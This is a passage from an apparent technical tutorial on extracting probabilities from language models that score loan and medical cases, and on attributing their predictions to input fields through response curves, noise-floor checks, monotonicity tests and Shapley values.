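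For Qwen3.8-27B, Li and colleagues found that the sum of the two token probabilities was on average 0.29 above or below 1. For the label "entailment", meaning that one sentence follows from another, the model gave an average probability of 0.11 to the claim that the label applied and only 0.42 to the claim that it didn't. It answered "no" to both questions in 196 of 480 pairs. The stated probabilities had a smaller average error, 0.12, but the errors that did occur were often large. In 47 pairs the model accepted both a claim and its opposite. Random variation was much too small to explain these errors.

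Other models may be more consistent. Li and colleagues cite a comparison in which GPT-5 passed this test almost perfectly. They also tested Jev, a commercial decision model, which had an average error of 0.06.

The wording of the question determines which probability a loan trace reads out. AlMarri and colleagues asked for the probability of repayment, while Datta and Prahallad asked for the probability of default. In a regression, changing the signs of the contributions to one probability gives the contributions to the other. To find out whether this works in a language model, someone would have to run the attribution again with the opposite question.

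Asking a model for the probabilities of an event and its opposite in the same prompt usually makes the two answers add up to 1. In *Recovering Event Probabilities from Large Language Model Embeddings via Axiomatic Constraints* (2025), Google's Gemma estimated the probabilities of dice rolls. When it received both questions together and could reason before answering, its estimates almost always added up to 1 and were more accurate than separate estimates. The reasoning may have caused some of the improvement. The agreement alone is weak evidence of a better estimate, since a model can get the second probability by subtracting the first from 1.

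Combining the answers to two separate questions is less reliable. Nan and colleagues tried it on 300 loans. When asked once to state a probability, GPT-4.1-mini scored a defaulter above a non-defaulter 61% of the time. Combining the two answers lowered this to 49%, no better than chance, but raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate from 54% to 59%.

### Why the same prompt can give different answers

The temperature setting controls how randomly a model picks its next token. At temperature 1, it picks each token with the probability the network assigned to it, and at 0 it always picks the most probable one. Answers can vary slightly even at 0, so Liu and colleagues ran each set-up twice.

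Computers round intermediate results, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the total. In the usual 64-bit arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 comes to 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) comes to 0.6. A company's servers process several users' prompts together in a batch, and the size of the batch can change the order in which the software adds numbers. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that the same prompt can therefore get slightly different logits from one run to the next, depending on the other prompts in its batch. Willison (2025) quotes a report by Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, that gives this as the main reason online models give inconsistent answers.

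The differences in the logits are tiny, but *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) notes that they can change which token ranks first when two scores are close. How much this matters depends on how the probability is read out. If "35" and "65" are almost tied as the next token, a difference in the last digit of a logit can move the stated probability from 0.35 to 0.65, even though the probabilities of the two tokens hardly change.

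*Beyond Reproducibility* (Fu, Martínez and colleagues, 2026) measured this variation in the token probabilities themselves, using four open models and batches of 2 to 16 prompts. Probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 varied considerably, and those near 0 and 1 varied much less, so token probabilities vary most for borderline applicants. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, repeating a question changed Qwen's token probability by 0.005 on average, so an attribution of 0.10 would be easy to distinguish from this variation, but one of 0.005 would not.

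People who run a model themselves can remove this source of variation. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes software that does its arithmetic the same way whatever the batch size. Users of a closed model have fewer options. According to *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026), OpenAI warns that identical requests may produce slightly different outputs over time. To help users track such changes, OpenAI provides a seed, a number that fixes the random choices, and a "system fingerprint", both of which are worth saving with the prediction.

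### Averaging repeated answers

Another option is to accept the variation, send the prompt many times and average the answers. The average can be the share of "Yes" answers or the mean of the stated probabilities. *Exploring the Potential for Large Language Models to Demonstrate Rational Probabilistic Beliefs* (2025), for example, averages five stated probabilities for each claim.

The share of "Yes" answers takes many repetitions to become precise. If the model answers "Yes" with probability p, the standard error of the share after n answers is

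√(p(1 − p) / n)

With p = 0.3, the standard error of the share is 0.14 for ten answers, 0.08 for thirty and 0.05 for a hundred. Jang and colleagues found that they needed about 30 answers per patient before the share was better than a single stated probability at identifying which patients died.

Averaging stated probabilities takes fewer answers than counting "Yes" and "No" responses, because each probability carries more information, but the benefit of averaging can be small. On the loan data of Nan and colleagues, GPT-4.1-mini scored defaulters above non-defaulters 61% of the time with one stated probability, 63% with the mean of five and 64% with the mean of ten. Averaging didn't improve Gemini 2.5 Pro's results. Averaging reduces random variation but not consistent bias. When Li and colleagues averaged two answers from Jev, its error on opposite questions stayed almost the same.

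The amount of random variation also depends on the fields in the prompt. Zhang, Verma and colleagues (2024) found in *Understanding the Relationship between Prompts and Response Uncertainty in Large Language Models* that answers vary less when the prompt contains more relevant information. Attribution methods often remove fields, so the shortened prompts may need more repetitions than the complete one.

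### When the model reasons first

Many models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. The answer token then depends on that text as well as on the prompt, which can make its probability almost useless. Jang and colleagues compared answering immediately with reasoning first on 3,228 patients. The probability of gpt-oss-120b's preferred answer ranged from 0.5 to 1 when it answered immediately, but never fell below 0.9998 when it reasoned first.

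The main reason is that the reasoning often contains the answer. In 72% of the texts by gpt-oss-120b and 44% of those by Qwen3-14B, the last thing before the answer was a verdict such as "this patient is likely to die". The answer token then mostly repeats that verdict. The reasoning also tended to include evidence for only one outcome. Two texts about the same patient could reach opposite conclusions, one citing only signs of decline and the other only signs of recovery.

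The uncertainty is still there, but it has moved to an earlier point, when the model "chooses" which text to write. The overall probability of a "Yes" is an average over all the texts it could have written:

P(Yes | prompt) = Σ P(text | prompt) × P(Yes | prompt, text)

An analyst can keep one text fixed or average over many, and the results may be very different. Suppose that 60% of the texts for our loan applicant predict default, 40% predict no default, and the answer follows the text 99.9% of the time. The average probability of default is 0.60. With one fewer late payment, 45% of the texts predict default, and the average falls to 0.45. If the analyst instead keeps one of the texts that predict default and changes only the prompt, the token probability might go from 0.999 to 0.998. In this example, the number of late payments affects the answer almost entirely by changing which text the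 model writes.

Keeping the reasoning text fixed takes little compute and removes the randomness of sampling. It shows how the numbers in the prompt still affect the prediction after the reasoning has been written. But the fixed text may mention "two late payments" when the changed prompt contains only one, a contradiction that would not arise with a real applicant. Measuring how the applicant's data affected the decision therefore requires averaging over newly generated reasoning texts, which takes many runs.

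As a third method, Jang and colleagues propose training the model to write the evidence for each outcome separately and then answer without stating a conclusion in between. This makes the token probabilities usable again, but they come from a newly trained model, so they can't explain the original model's predictions.

### Forecasts with several digits

A forecast such as next month's electricity demand is a number rather than a "Yes" or "No". The model can write any number, usually over several tokens, and each token depends on the ones before it. If every digit is a token, the probability of "42" is the probability of "4", times the probability of "2" after "4", times the probability of stopping there. The first token alone reveals little about the number, since a "4" could be the start of 4, 42 or 4,200.

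The number that the model writes at temperature 0 may not be its most probable forecast. Say the first digit is "1" with probability 0.55 and "2" with probability 0.45. After a "1", the most likely second digit is "5", with probability 0.2. After a "2", it is "0", with probability 0.9. The model writes 15, which has a probability of 0.11, although 20 has a probability of about 0.41. Analysts therefore usually sample many forecasts and explain their mean, their median or the width of their range. These are separate readouts, since a field could leave the mean unchanged and make the range much wider.

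*Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression* describes a way to avoid the sampling. The researchers gave Llama-2-7B about 66,000 artificial series of numbers and sampled 100 forecasts for each. They then trained a small model, known as a probe, to predict the mean and median of those forecasts, as well as the temperature-0 forecast, from Llama's internal vectors at the last token of each series. One part of the probe estimates the order of magnitude, and the other estimates the value within it.

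The probe got the order of magnitude right more than 90% of the time. On series with values between −1 and 1, its mean squared error for the model's average forecast was 0.006, compared with 0.035 for the average of the series. A second type of probe estimated the range of the forecasts, and its 90% intervals contained about 91% of the sampled forecasts. This shows that the probe described the model's uncertainty well, not that the model's forecasts were right 90% of the time. As a forecast of the true next value, the probe's answer was about as accurate as the mean of 20 to 25 sampled forecasts.

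The probe did less well on unfamiliar data. When the researchers trained it on some real datasets and tested it on others, its 90% intervals contained 82% of the model's forecasts. When they trained it on artificial series alone, the intervals contained 68%. The method also needs access to the network's interior, a new probe for each model and many sampled forecasts to train it on. It is attractive for tracing because each changed prompt would need only one pass through the network. But an attribution computed this way explains the probe's estimate, so the analyst should compare that estimate with real samples from the model for at least a few of the changed prompts.

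### Choosing a readout

If a lender has already made a decision, the attribution should explain the number it used. If it rejected an applicant because Claude wrote "0.65", that number is the stated probability, even if another readout would be easier to analyse. Someone can choose the readout only when designing a system or studying a model.

The token probability is best for measuring small effects because it needs only one run and can register small differences. *Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT* cites earlier work on health questions in which it was more accurate than the stated probability, especially for smaller models. However, it requires access to the model's token probabilities, and the model can't reason freely before answering. Stated probabilities work with every model and are the obvious choice when people will see the number itself. Jang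 and colleagues trained their own model on token probabilities, but used stated probabilities to test GPT-5.1 and other models that they had not trained and that reasoned first.

When a model reasons before it answers, only one of these readouts, the average over repeated answers, includes the numbers' effect on the reasoning. It also takes the most computation, because attribution repeats the sampling for each altered prompt. With ten fields, each applicant needs eleven prompts (the complete one and ten with one field removed), so running each prompt 30 times takes 330 runs. Forecasts need the distribution over whole numbers, at least when the user cares about the range. For a hospital planning its beds, a field that doubles the uncertainty may be as important as one that raises the forecast.

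## Measuring how the probability responds to one number

Measuring sensitivity in a language model takes a second prompt. In a logistic regression, a formula gives the slope: the field's coefficient times p(1 − p). For the loan applicant, whose probability of default was 0.52, each extra thousand of income changes the probability by about

−0.02 × 0.52 × 0.48 = −0.005

This slope is a derivative, the rate of change at exactly 42 thousand. A number in a language model's prompt has no derivative.

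### Why the derivative is missing

A derivative describes what happens as a change shrinks towards zero, so the input must be able to change by arbitrarily small amounts. The vectors that a language model looks up for its tokens can change this way, and some attribution methods use derivatives with respect to them. But the text of a prompt can change only in whole tokens. "41" and "42" are different tokens, and the point halfway between their vectors isn't the vector for any token. A prompt can contain 41.5, but only as a longer series of tokens such as "41", "." and "5".

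Anyone who runs an open model can still feed it the in-between vectors. *Language Models Are Implicitly Continuous* (2025) did this with pairs of questions, such as whether apples can be eaten raw and whether bananas can. It moved from one question to the other in 40 steps and recorded how steeply the scores for "yes" and "no" changed. The result describes the network, but no user can type the inputs in between. The method also needs both texts to have the same number of tokens, so the paper left out pairs of different lengths. In a model that gives each digit its own token, this would rule out comparing a prompt containing 99 with the same prompt containing 100.

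The practical substitute is a finite difference,

f(x + h) − f(x)

where f is the readout, x the original value and h the size of the step. Dividing the difference by h gives the average slope per unit. If the readout is 0.52 with "income: 42 thousand" and 0.47 with "income: 52 thousand", the difference is −0.05 and the slope is −0.005 per thousand.

### Choosing the size of the step

A small change in the number gives the closest approximation to a derivative, but the model may round the probability it states, which can hide the effect. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) found that models tended to state their confidence in multiples of five, even on a scale that ended at 73.

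Take an invented applicant for whom the model behaves as if the risk were 0.35 at an income of 42 thousand and fell by 0.004 with each extra thousand. The model writes the nearest multiple of 0.05:

| Income (thousands) | 42 | 43 | 48 | 49 | 60 | 61 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Underlying risk | 0.350 | 0.346 | 0.326 | 0.322 | 0.278 | 0.274 |
| Written answer | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.25 |

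After each jump, the rounded probability stays constant for about 12 thousand, since 0.05 / 0.004 = 12.5. Stepping from 42 to 43 therefore gives a slope of zero, while stepping from 48 to 49 gives −0.05, more than 12 times the true slope. Rounding can change the difference between two probabilities by up to 0.05 whatever the step, so for a step of h thousand the error in the slope is at most 0.05 / h. With a step of 25 thousand the error is at most 0.002, but the slope is then an average over a wide range of incomes and may hide a bend within it.

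Going from 99 to 100 also lengthens the text by a digit and, in some models, a token. Comparing this step with its neighbours, 98 to 99 and 100 to 101, helps to separate the effect of the larger value from that of the longer text. If the probability jumps only between 99 and 100, the cause may be the new digit, or the model may treat 100 as a meaningful threshold.

Whether a number is round may also affect the prediction. *Does Slightly Mean Somewhat?* (2026) tested how far a model moves an allocation when the instruction contains a word like "slightly". When the starting figures were irregular, such as 18% or 53%, the changes were irregular too, such as 0.164 or 0.094. This observation is preliminary, but it is a reason to prefer steps that don't change whether the number is round, such as 42 to 52, over a step from 40 to 41.

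Slopes for different fields are hard to compare because they depend on the fields' units. Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate modeling for interpreting black-box LLMs in medical predictions*, had three language models estimate the ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease for 20,000 simulated patients, ten times each, and fitted a linear regression to the answers. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the coefficient was 3.948 for waist-hip ratio and 0.053 for uric acid. The first is about 75 times the second, but they can't be compared directly because a full unit of waist-hip ratio is far more than the difference between two ordinary people, while a one-unit difference in uric acid is common.

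To compare fields, an analyst can choose steps that are equally common among real applicants, for example from the 25th to the 75th percentile of each field. The unit in the prompt should stay the same, because changing "42 thousand" to "43000" changes the notation as well as the income.

### How many answers a small change requires

If the same prompt gives varying answers, the analyst has to compare averages. A standard formula gives the number of answers needed from each of the two prompts:

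n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / δ²

Here σ is the standard deviation of single answers and δ is the change to detect. The 1.96 corresponds to a test at the 5% level, which raises a false alarm 5% of the time when there is no change. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, meaning that the test detects a real change of size δ 80% of the time. If single answers have a standard deviation of 0.05 and the change is 0.01, then

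n = 2 × 7.84 × 0.0025 / 0.0001 = 392

The comparison requires 784 answers in total. A change of 0.05 would require 16 per prompt, because the number needed is inversely proportional to the square of the change.

A larger step therefore saves a great deal of computation. With a slope of 0.004 per thousand, a step of one thousand changes the probability by 0.004, and detecting this takes 2,450 answers per prompt. A step of ten thousand takes 25 answers per prompt, provided the response is roughly a straight line over that range. Using token probabilities takes even less computation. If their standard deviation between runs were 0.005, four runs per prompt would detect a change of 0.01.

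Averaging can also recover changes that rounding hides, but only if the answers vary. If a model writes 0.35 all 392 times, the average contains no more information than the first answer. At a higher temperature, the same model might write 0.30, 0.35 or 0.40, and a small change in the risk would alter how often each one appears.

### Drawing the response curve

One step describes the response in one place. To see the whole response, the analyst sweeps the value over its plausible range, for example from 20 to 100 thousand in steps of ten, and leaves the other fields as they are. The result for one applicant is an individual conditional expectation curve, or ICE curve. Averaging the curves of many applicants gives the partial dependence. In symbols, the partial dependence at the value v is

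PD(v) = (1/n) × Σ f(v, other fields of applicant i)

where the sum runs over n applicants. Hall (2018), in *On the Art and Science of Explainable Machine Learning*, recommends plotting the two together, because a gap between the average and the individual curves often indicates an interaction, meaning that the effect of one field depends on another.

An example is the earlier either-or model, in which a debt ratio above 0.30 or two late payments are enough to raise the output from 0.2 to 0.8. If half of the applicants have a ratio of 0.31 and half have 0.25, the curves for late payments are:

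| Late payments | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants with a ratio of 0.31 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Applicants with a ratio of 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The second late payment makes no difference to the probability in the first group and raises it by 0.6 in the second. The average increase, 0.3, applies to no one in either group, so a lender who quoted it to our applicant, whose ratio is 0.31, would be wrong.

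The average can be a straight line even when the individual curves are wavy. *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (2026) illustrates the two kinds of curve with the function sin(x₁ + x₂) + x₁. If the values of x₂ are spread evenly over a full cycle, the sine averages out to zero, and the partial dependence on x₁ is a straight line with a slope of 1. The slope of each individual curve varies between 0 and 2.

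Such differences are easier to see when all the curves start from the same point. *Global Sensitivity Analysis for Engineering Design Based on Individual Conditional Expectations* (2025) subtracts each curve's value at a common anchor, leaving only the changes. For the loan data, the anchor could be an income of 42 thousand. If the curves then spread apart, the probability responds differently to income for different applicants, and an analyst can look for the field that separates them. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026) suggests drawing separate average curves for different values of a second field.

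Testing nine incomes for each of 200 applicants takes 1,800 prompts for a single field, before any repetition. In *Transparency, Auditability and eXplainability of Machine Learning Models in Credit Scoring*, Bücker, Szepannek and colleagues (2020) say the main drawback of individual curves is having to trace every field separately, even though they used conventional models, which answer almost instantly. Someone explaining only one decision can skip the average and draw the curves for that applicant alone.

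### Rows that make no sense

Holding the other fields fixed can produce applicants who couldn't exist. Suppose an analyst raises the income from 42 to 150 thousand and leaves the debt-to-income ratio at 0.31. This also raises the applicant's implied debt payments from 13 to 46.5 thousand. To keep the payments the same, the analyst has to lower the ratio to 0.09. A sweep that fixes the ratio measures the effect of a higher income with proportionally higher debts, while a sweep that fixes the payments measures the effect of a higher income alone.

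Hall warns that partial dependence can mislead when fields are strongly correlated, and *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* advises against using it at all in that case. Both discuss conventional models. A language model might also react to the contradiction between fields, for example by treating the application as a mistake or a fraud. Han and colleagues drew each of their 20 risk factors from its own distribution, which makes their effects easier to separate but probably gave some patients odd combinations, such as severe obesity with a slim waist.

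Changing the related fields together avoids the odd rows, but the analyst must then choose how they move, and that choice can change the result. *Responsiveness Verification* (2025) tested whether changing simulated patients' cancer status moved their predicted survival in the wrong direction in a conventional model from organ transplantation. Among patients aged 40 to 59, this happened about 10% of the time under one assumption about how their other values vary, and more than half the time under two others. Most of the violations under those two assumptions were not statistically significant after a correction for the number of tests. A report of a response curve should therefore state which fields moved and which stayed fixed.

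### Finding the noise floor

The noise floor is the amount by which a result varies for reasons unrelated to the number being tested. Liu and colleagues estimated part of it by running identical prompts twice. Rewording the prompt gives a stricter test, because it includes the model's reactions to phrasing. Here are invented results for four wordings of the loan prompt:

| Wording | Two late payments | One late payment | Change |
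|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.52 | 0.45 | −0.07 |
| B | 0.61 | 0.55 | −0.06 |
| C | 0.44 | 0.38 | −0.06 |
| D | 0.57 | 0.47 | −0.10 |

With two late payments, the probability ranges from 0.44 to 0.61 depending on the wording. Within each wording, going from two late payments to one lowers the probability by only 0.06 to 0.10. Comparing wording C with two late payments (0.44) to wording A with one (0.45) would therefore wrongly suggest that a late payment *lowers* the risk. The comparison should use the same wording on both sides, and the noise floor for the effect is the spread of the changes across wordings. An effect of 0.07 stands out against that spread, but an effect of 0.01 would not.

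An analyst can also check the measurement by changing an irrelevant field. *Reliability Auditing for Downstream LLM tasks in Psychiatry* (2026) added clinically irrelevant details to patient descriptions and asked language models for the risk of hospitalisation. GPT-4o mini's scores became less stable under all four prompt styles, while the effect on Gemini's scores was significant under only one. In the loan prompt, the analyst could change the application number and see how far the probability moves. If changing the income moves the probability no further than that, the measured effect of income means little.

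### Checking the direction

For many fields, people know in advance which way the prediction should move. For example, more late payments shouldn't lower the estimated risk of default. A model is monotonic in a field if its output never moves the wrong way as that field increases. *Talking Trees* (2025) measures this with an index based on individual curves. The index is +1 if the prediction moves as expected for every row, and 0 if it moves the wrong way as often as the right way.

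The expectation can be wrong, however. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) proposes that a person who differs from another only in a favourable feature should not receive a worse judgement, but it allows for exceptions, such as very high incomes, which may go with unstable self-employment. Bücker and colleagues found an exception in home-equity loan data. Their model had to make risk move in only one direction with the number of months since the last missed payment. The default rates in the data didn't follow that pattern, so they merged two groups of borrowers by hand to make the rates fit.

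For most measurements, a higher value moved the estimated risk in the same direction across the language models that Han and colleagues tested. Uric acid was an exception. Higher values raised the estimated risk in GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet but lowered it in Gemini 1.5 Pro, although doctors associate high uric acid with more cardiovascular disease. Gemini's coefficient for waist-hip ratio was also negative, but too close to zero for its sign to be certain. These are average effects in models from 2024 or earlier, so they are weak evidence of how a newer model would respond for a single patient.

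*Counterfactual Analysis via Large Language Models* (2026) checked the direction of the response loan by loan, using a language model to predict how past loans would have turned out at different interest rates. A loan that the lender had written off should still fail at a higher rate, and 85.3% of the predictions followed this rule. A loan that the borrower had repaid should still be repaid at a lower rate, and 99.6% of the predictions followed this second rule. The 99.6% is less impressive than it looks because the model predicted failure for fewer than 10% of loans overall. A model that always predicted repayment would have scored 100% on the second rule and zero on the first.

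Conventional models can do much worse. *Fixing a Model That Learned Worse Cancer Means Lower Risk* (2026) trained XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, to predict whether bladder cancer would return. Making one feature of a patient's disease one level worse lowered the predicted risk in 47.5% of cases, compared with 41.1% for logistic regression. A second version of XGBoost, built to respond only in the right direction, made no such errors. Users of a language model have no setting that guarantees the right direction, so they have to check the curves for violations.

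### How smooth the responses are

A sweep in steps of ten thousand can miss sharp changes in the probability between steps. The first detailed maps of language models' predictions suggest that such changes can occur. Zhao, Nguyen and Grover (2024), in *Probing the Decision Boundaries of In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, put 128 solved cases in a prompt, each with two numbers and one of two labels. They then asked for the label at every point of a 50-by-50 grid. A straight line separated the two classes, and conventional classifiers found a smooth boundary. The language models, including GPT-4o, produced maps with patches of one label inside the area of the other.

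Larger models and more examples did not reliably remove the patches, even when accuracy improved, and shuffling the examples moved the boundary. Along a line through such a map, the answer can change from "No" to "Yes" and back, so a single finite difference might have either sign.

The maps may exaggerate the problem, because they show only the more probable label. A probability that varies between 0.49 and 0.51 looks as patchy as one that varies between 0.1 and 0.9. When Zhao and colleagues stored the weights of Llama-2-7B less precisely, the labels changed mostly where the probability was close to 0.5, which suggests some of the islands were borderline cases. Fine-tuning a model on 1,000 artificial classification tasks made its boundaries smoother.

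Garnelo and Czarnecki found more regular maps in a newer experiment. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 twenty tasks with two numbers per case, 60 solved cases and a grid of 400 points. Its answers matched those of a Gaussian process, a statistical method that predicts each point from the points around it, on 91.6% of the grid. Copying the label of the nearest solved case matched 91.0%. Most of the disagreements with the Gaussian process were near the boundaries. But Garnelo and Czarnecki took a majority vote over repeated answers, which removes many isolated errors, so the map from a single run, which is what a lender who asks once gets, could be patchier.

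This regularity disappears with more fields. Garnelo and Czarnecki compared Claude with 252 versions of conventional models on real datasets with more columns, and the closest one matched Claude's answer only 64.8% of the time. They also expanded their two-number tasks to as many as 64 columns, each a mixture of the original two numbers and so adding no new information. Claude's accuracy fell sharply, while that of conventional methods stayed the same or improved. A smooth response in a prompt with two fields is therefore weak evidence that the response will be smooth in a loan application with twenty.

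For *In-Context Function Learning in Large Language Models*, Akata, Voudouris and colleagues (2026) showed Qwen3 models up to 49 points from an artificial function and asked for the value at a new point. They then calculated which kind of function would make the models' predictions most likely. When the artificial function had one input, this was a jagged function with no slope anywhere. When it had three or four inputs, it was a very smooth one.

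The result for one input is uncertain, because jagged functions allow a wider range of values and so fit almost any prediction better. Even predictions from a smooth Gaussian process looked jagged by this measure. After a correction, smoother functions fit better in some cases, although the models' predictions still tended to match functions that vary over short distances. Fine-tuning on smooth functions made the predictions smoother, so the shape of a response curve can change when a company updates its model.

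Akata and colleagues also cite earlier work in which GPT-3 tended to predict that outputs would rise with inputs, unless the examples in the prompt suggested otherwise. A curve that rises with the number of late payments may therefore reflect both this tendency and what the model has learned about borrowers. Sweeping a field such as income, where risk should fall as the value rises, helps to tell the two apart. The sweep should include a few neighbouring values, such as 41, 42 and 43 thousand, because widely spaced points can't show whether the curve is jagged.

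## Dividing a prediction among the fields with Shapley values

A response curve shows the effect of one number while the rest of the prompt stays the same. When fields interact, their separate effects usually don't add up to the prediction, so dividing it among them requires a rule for sharing their joint effects. Most researchers use a rule from game theory that Lloyd Shapley worked out in 1953 for sharing a group's winnings among players who are worth more in some combinations than in others. In a prompt, the players are the fields, and the amount to share is the difference between the readout with all the fields and the readout with none.

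Suppose a prompt has two fields, A and B, and the model gives these invented readouts:

| Fields in the prompt | None | A only | B only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readout | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.50 |

If A comes first, it raises the readout from 0.20 to 0.50, a contribution of 0.30. If A comes after B, it raises the readout from 0.30 to 0.50, a contribution of 0.20. The average, 0.25, is A's Shapley value. B adds 0.10 when it comes first and nothing when it comes second, so its Shapley value is 0.05. The two values add up to 0.30, the full increase from 0.20 to 0.50.

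For any number of fields, the formula is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ f(S with i) − f(S) ]

Here φᵢ is the Shapley value of field i, M is the number of fields, and f(S) is the readout when the prompt contains only the fields in the subset S. The sum runs over every subset S of the other fields, and |S| is the number of fields in S. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the M fields in which exactly the fields in S come before field i. With three fields, it is 1/3 when S is empty, 1/6 when S contains one of the other fields, and 1/3 when it contains both.

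Researchers like this rule because it is the only one with a certain set of properties, which *llmSHAP* (Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik, 2025) examines for language models. These include that the scores add up to the full difference in the readout, that two fields with the same effect in every combination get the same score, and that a field that never changes the readout gets zero. The rule also gives sensible answers for simple models. In the logistic regression from the loan example, with zero as the reference value and logits as the unit, the Shapley values are the familiar −0.84 for income, 0.93 for the debt ratio and 1.0 for late payments.

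### What it means for a field to be absent

The formula needs readouts for prompts with some fields missing, and an analyst can remove a field in several ways. Suppose the readouts above came from deleting fields, and the analyst now replaces their values with "unknown" instead. The complete prompt still gives 0.50, and so does the prompt with only A. But the prompt with two unknowns gives 0.35 instead of 0.20, and the one with only B gives 0.45 instead of 0.30. A now adds 0.15 when it comes first and 0.05 when it comes second, so its Shapley value falls from 0.25 to 0.10, even though the applicant, the model and the prediction haven't changed.

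Shapley's proof that only one rule has the right properties doesn't settle this, because it takes the readout for every subset as given. As *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) points out, there are therefore many Shapley values for the same prediction. The four main options for a prompt answer different questions:

| What replaces the field | Example | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
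| Nothing | The income line disappears | What changed because the model received this fact? |
| A placeholder | "income: unknown" | What changed because the value was known and not "unknown"? |
| A reference value | "income: 60 thousand" | Why does this prediction differ from the one for a particular other applicant? |
| Values from background rows | The incomes of several other applicants, with the results averaged | Why does this prediction differ from the average for those applicants? |

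Omission suits language models because a prompt with one line fewer is still an ordinary prompt, whereas a regression needs a value for every input. But omission removes the field's name together with its value, so the score for late payments also includes any effect of mentioning them at all. The model may also infer a missing income from the applicant's occupation. A placeholder such as "unknown" keeps the name and the layout, but the word can also affect the prediction, since a model might treat an applicant with an unknown income as someone with something to hide.

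Reference values avoid both problems, but the choice of value strongly affects the scores. Zero is a common choice, but its implications depend on the field, since zero late payments suggests a good borrower while zero income suggests one in serious financial trouble. In conventional models, the meaning of zero can also depend on how a field is coded. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) shows two equivalent linear models that code gender differently and therefore produce different attributions with a zero reference. Using the average as the reference removes that discrepancy, but in a prompt it can produce odd text such as "late payments: 0.7".

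*Shapley in Context* (2026) argues for using reference values with language models that read financial text. It shows that the resulting scores preserve several properties required by financial common sense, mainly related to monotonicity. This makes it easier to compare the same field across models, but it doesn't determine which reference applicant a lender should choose.

The analyst can replace the single reference applicant with several real ones, called background rows, filling the missing fields from each row in turn and averaging the readouts. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two main ways to draw these rows. Marginal sampling takes any row from the data, so it can combine this applicant's income with another person's debts that are incompatible with it. Conditional sampling takes only rows that resemble the applicant in the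 fields still present, which keeps the combinations realistic but is hard to do with many fields.

The two kinds of sampling can disagree about whether a field matters. For example, a model might use only the debt ratio, returning 0.6 for a high ratio and 0.2 for a low one. Half of the applicants have a high ratio, and they are exactly the ones with a low income. For an applicant with a high ratio, marginal sampling gives the ratio a Shapley value of 0.2 and income zero. Under conditional sampling, each field gets 0.1 because knowing the income already reveals the ratio. Marginal sampling therefore credits only the inputs the model uses, while conditional sampling also credits inputs that carry the same information. A lender that has to name the factors it scored needs the marginal version.

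Oliveira e Silva and her co-authors compared eight versions of the Shapley value on five datasets, including one on real-world fraud, using logistic regression and LightGBM, a decision-tree model. The rankings of the fields fell into groups, and those based on a zero reference differed from those based on background data. They also collected 3,735 case reviews from 37 people, some of them professional fraud analysts. None of the eight versions made the reviewers' decisions more accurate, but seeing an explanation made the reviewers more confident. The researchers did not test language models, but there is little reason to expect reviewers to be more careful with those.

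### Removing whole fields

A field usually takes up several tokens, and some attribution methods for text score each token separately. Chaudhary and colleagues give the example of "Age: 50", which their tokeniser splits into four tokens. Deleting only the "5" leaves "Age: 0", so the model then predicts for a newborn, and the change in the readout measures the effect of an absurd value.

Adding up each field's token scores afterwards doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the model raises its estimate by 0.30 only if it can read both the debt ratio and the number of late payments. The ratio takes two tokens and the number of late payments takes one. All three tokens are necessary, so each gets 0.10, which gives the ratio 0.20 and late payments 0.10. If the analyst treats each field as a unit, both get 0.15. The ratio looked twice as important only because the tokeniser had split it into two tokens.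 Another model's tokeniser could produce different scores, even if both models responded identically to every applicant.

### How many prompts it takes

With 21 fields there are 2²¹ subsets, or about 2.1 million, so nobody computes the formula exactly. The usual shortcut is to sample orders. The analyst starts with a background row, replaces its values with the applicant's own in a random order, and runs the prompt after each replacement. One pass through M fields takes M + 1 prompts and gives one contribution for every field. With T orders and B background rows, the number of calls to the model is about

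T × (M + 1) × B

*Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* (AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues, 2025) used this method to compare the Shapley values of four small open models with the models' own explanations of which fields mattered. The loan data have 21 fields, and the study sampled four orders with five background rows, so each applicant took 4 × 22 × 5 = 440 calls, or 110,000 calls for the 250 loans explained. The true number may be nearly twice as high, because the paper also gives a rule of about two prompts per field for each order, which would mean 4 × 42 × 5 = 840 calls per applicant. The software probably runs through each order forwards and backwards.

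They estimate that Kernel SHAP, the main alternative, would have taken about 2,205 calls per applicant. Omission needs far fewer calls than either method because it uses no background rows. With omission, four orders would take only 88 calls.

But four orders is a small sample. In the two-field example, A contributes 0.30 in half of the orders and 0.20 in the other half, a standard deviation of 0.05. After four random orders, the standard error of A's score is 0.05 / √4 = 0.025, which is half of B's Shapley value. One call per prompt is also enough only if the readout is stable. If the analyst has to average 30 answers per prompt, the 440 calls become 13,200.

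Naudot and colleagues tried to reduce the number of calls by moving a window along the prompt. They computed exact Shapley values within each window of three neighbouring fields and left all the other fields in place. For 21 fields, this takes at most 19 × 8 = 152 calls. But a field's score then depends on which fields are next to it, and the order of fields in a serialised table is arbitrary. They constructed a case in which two fields with identical roles get scores of 1/2 and 1/4.

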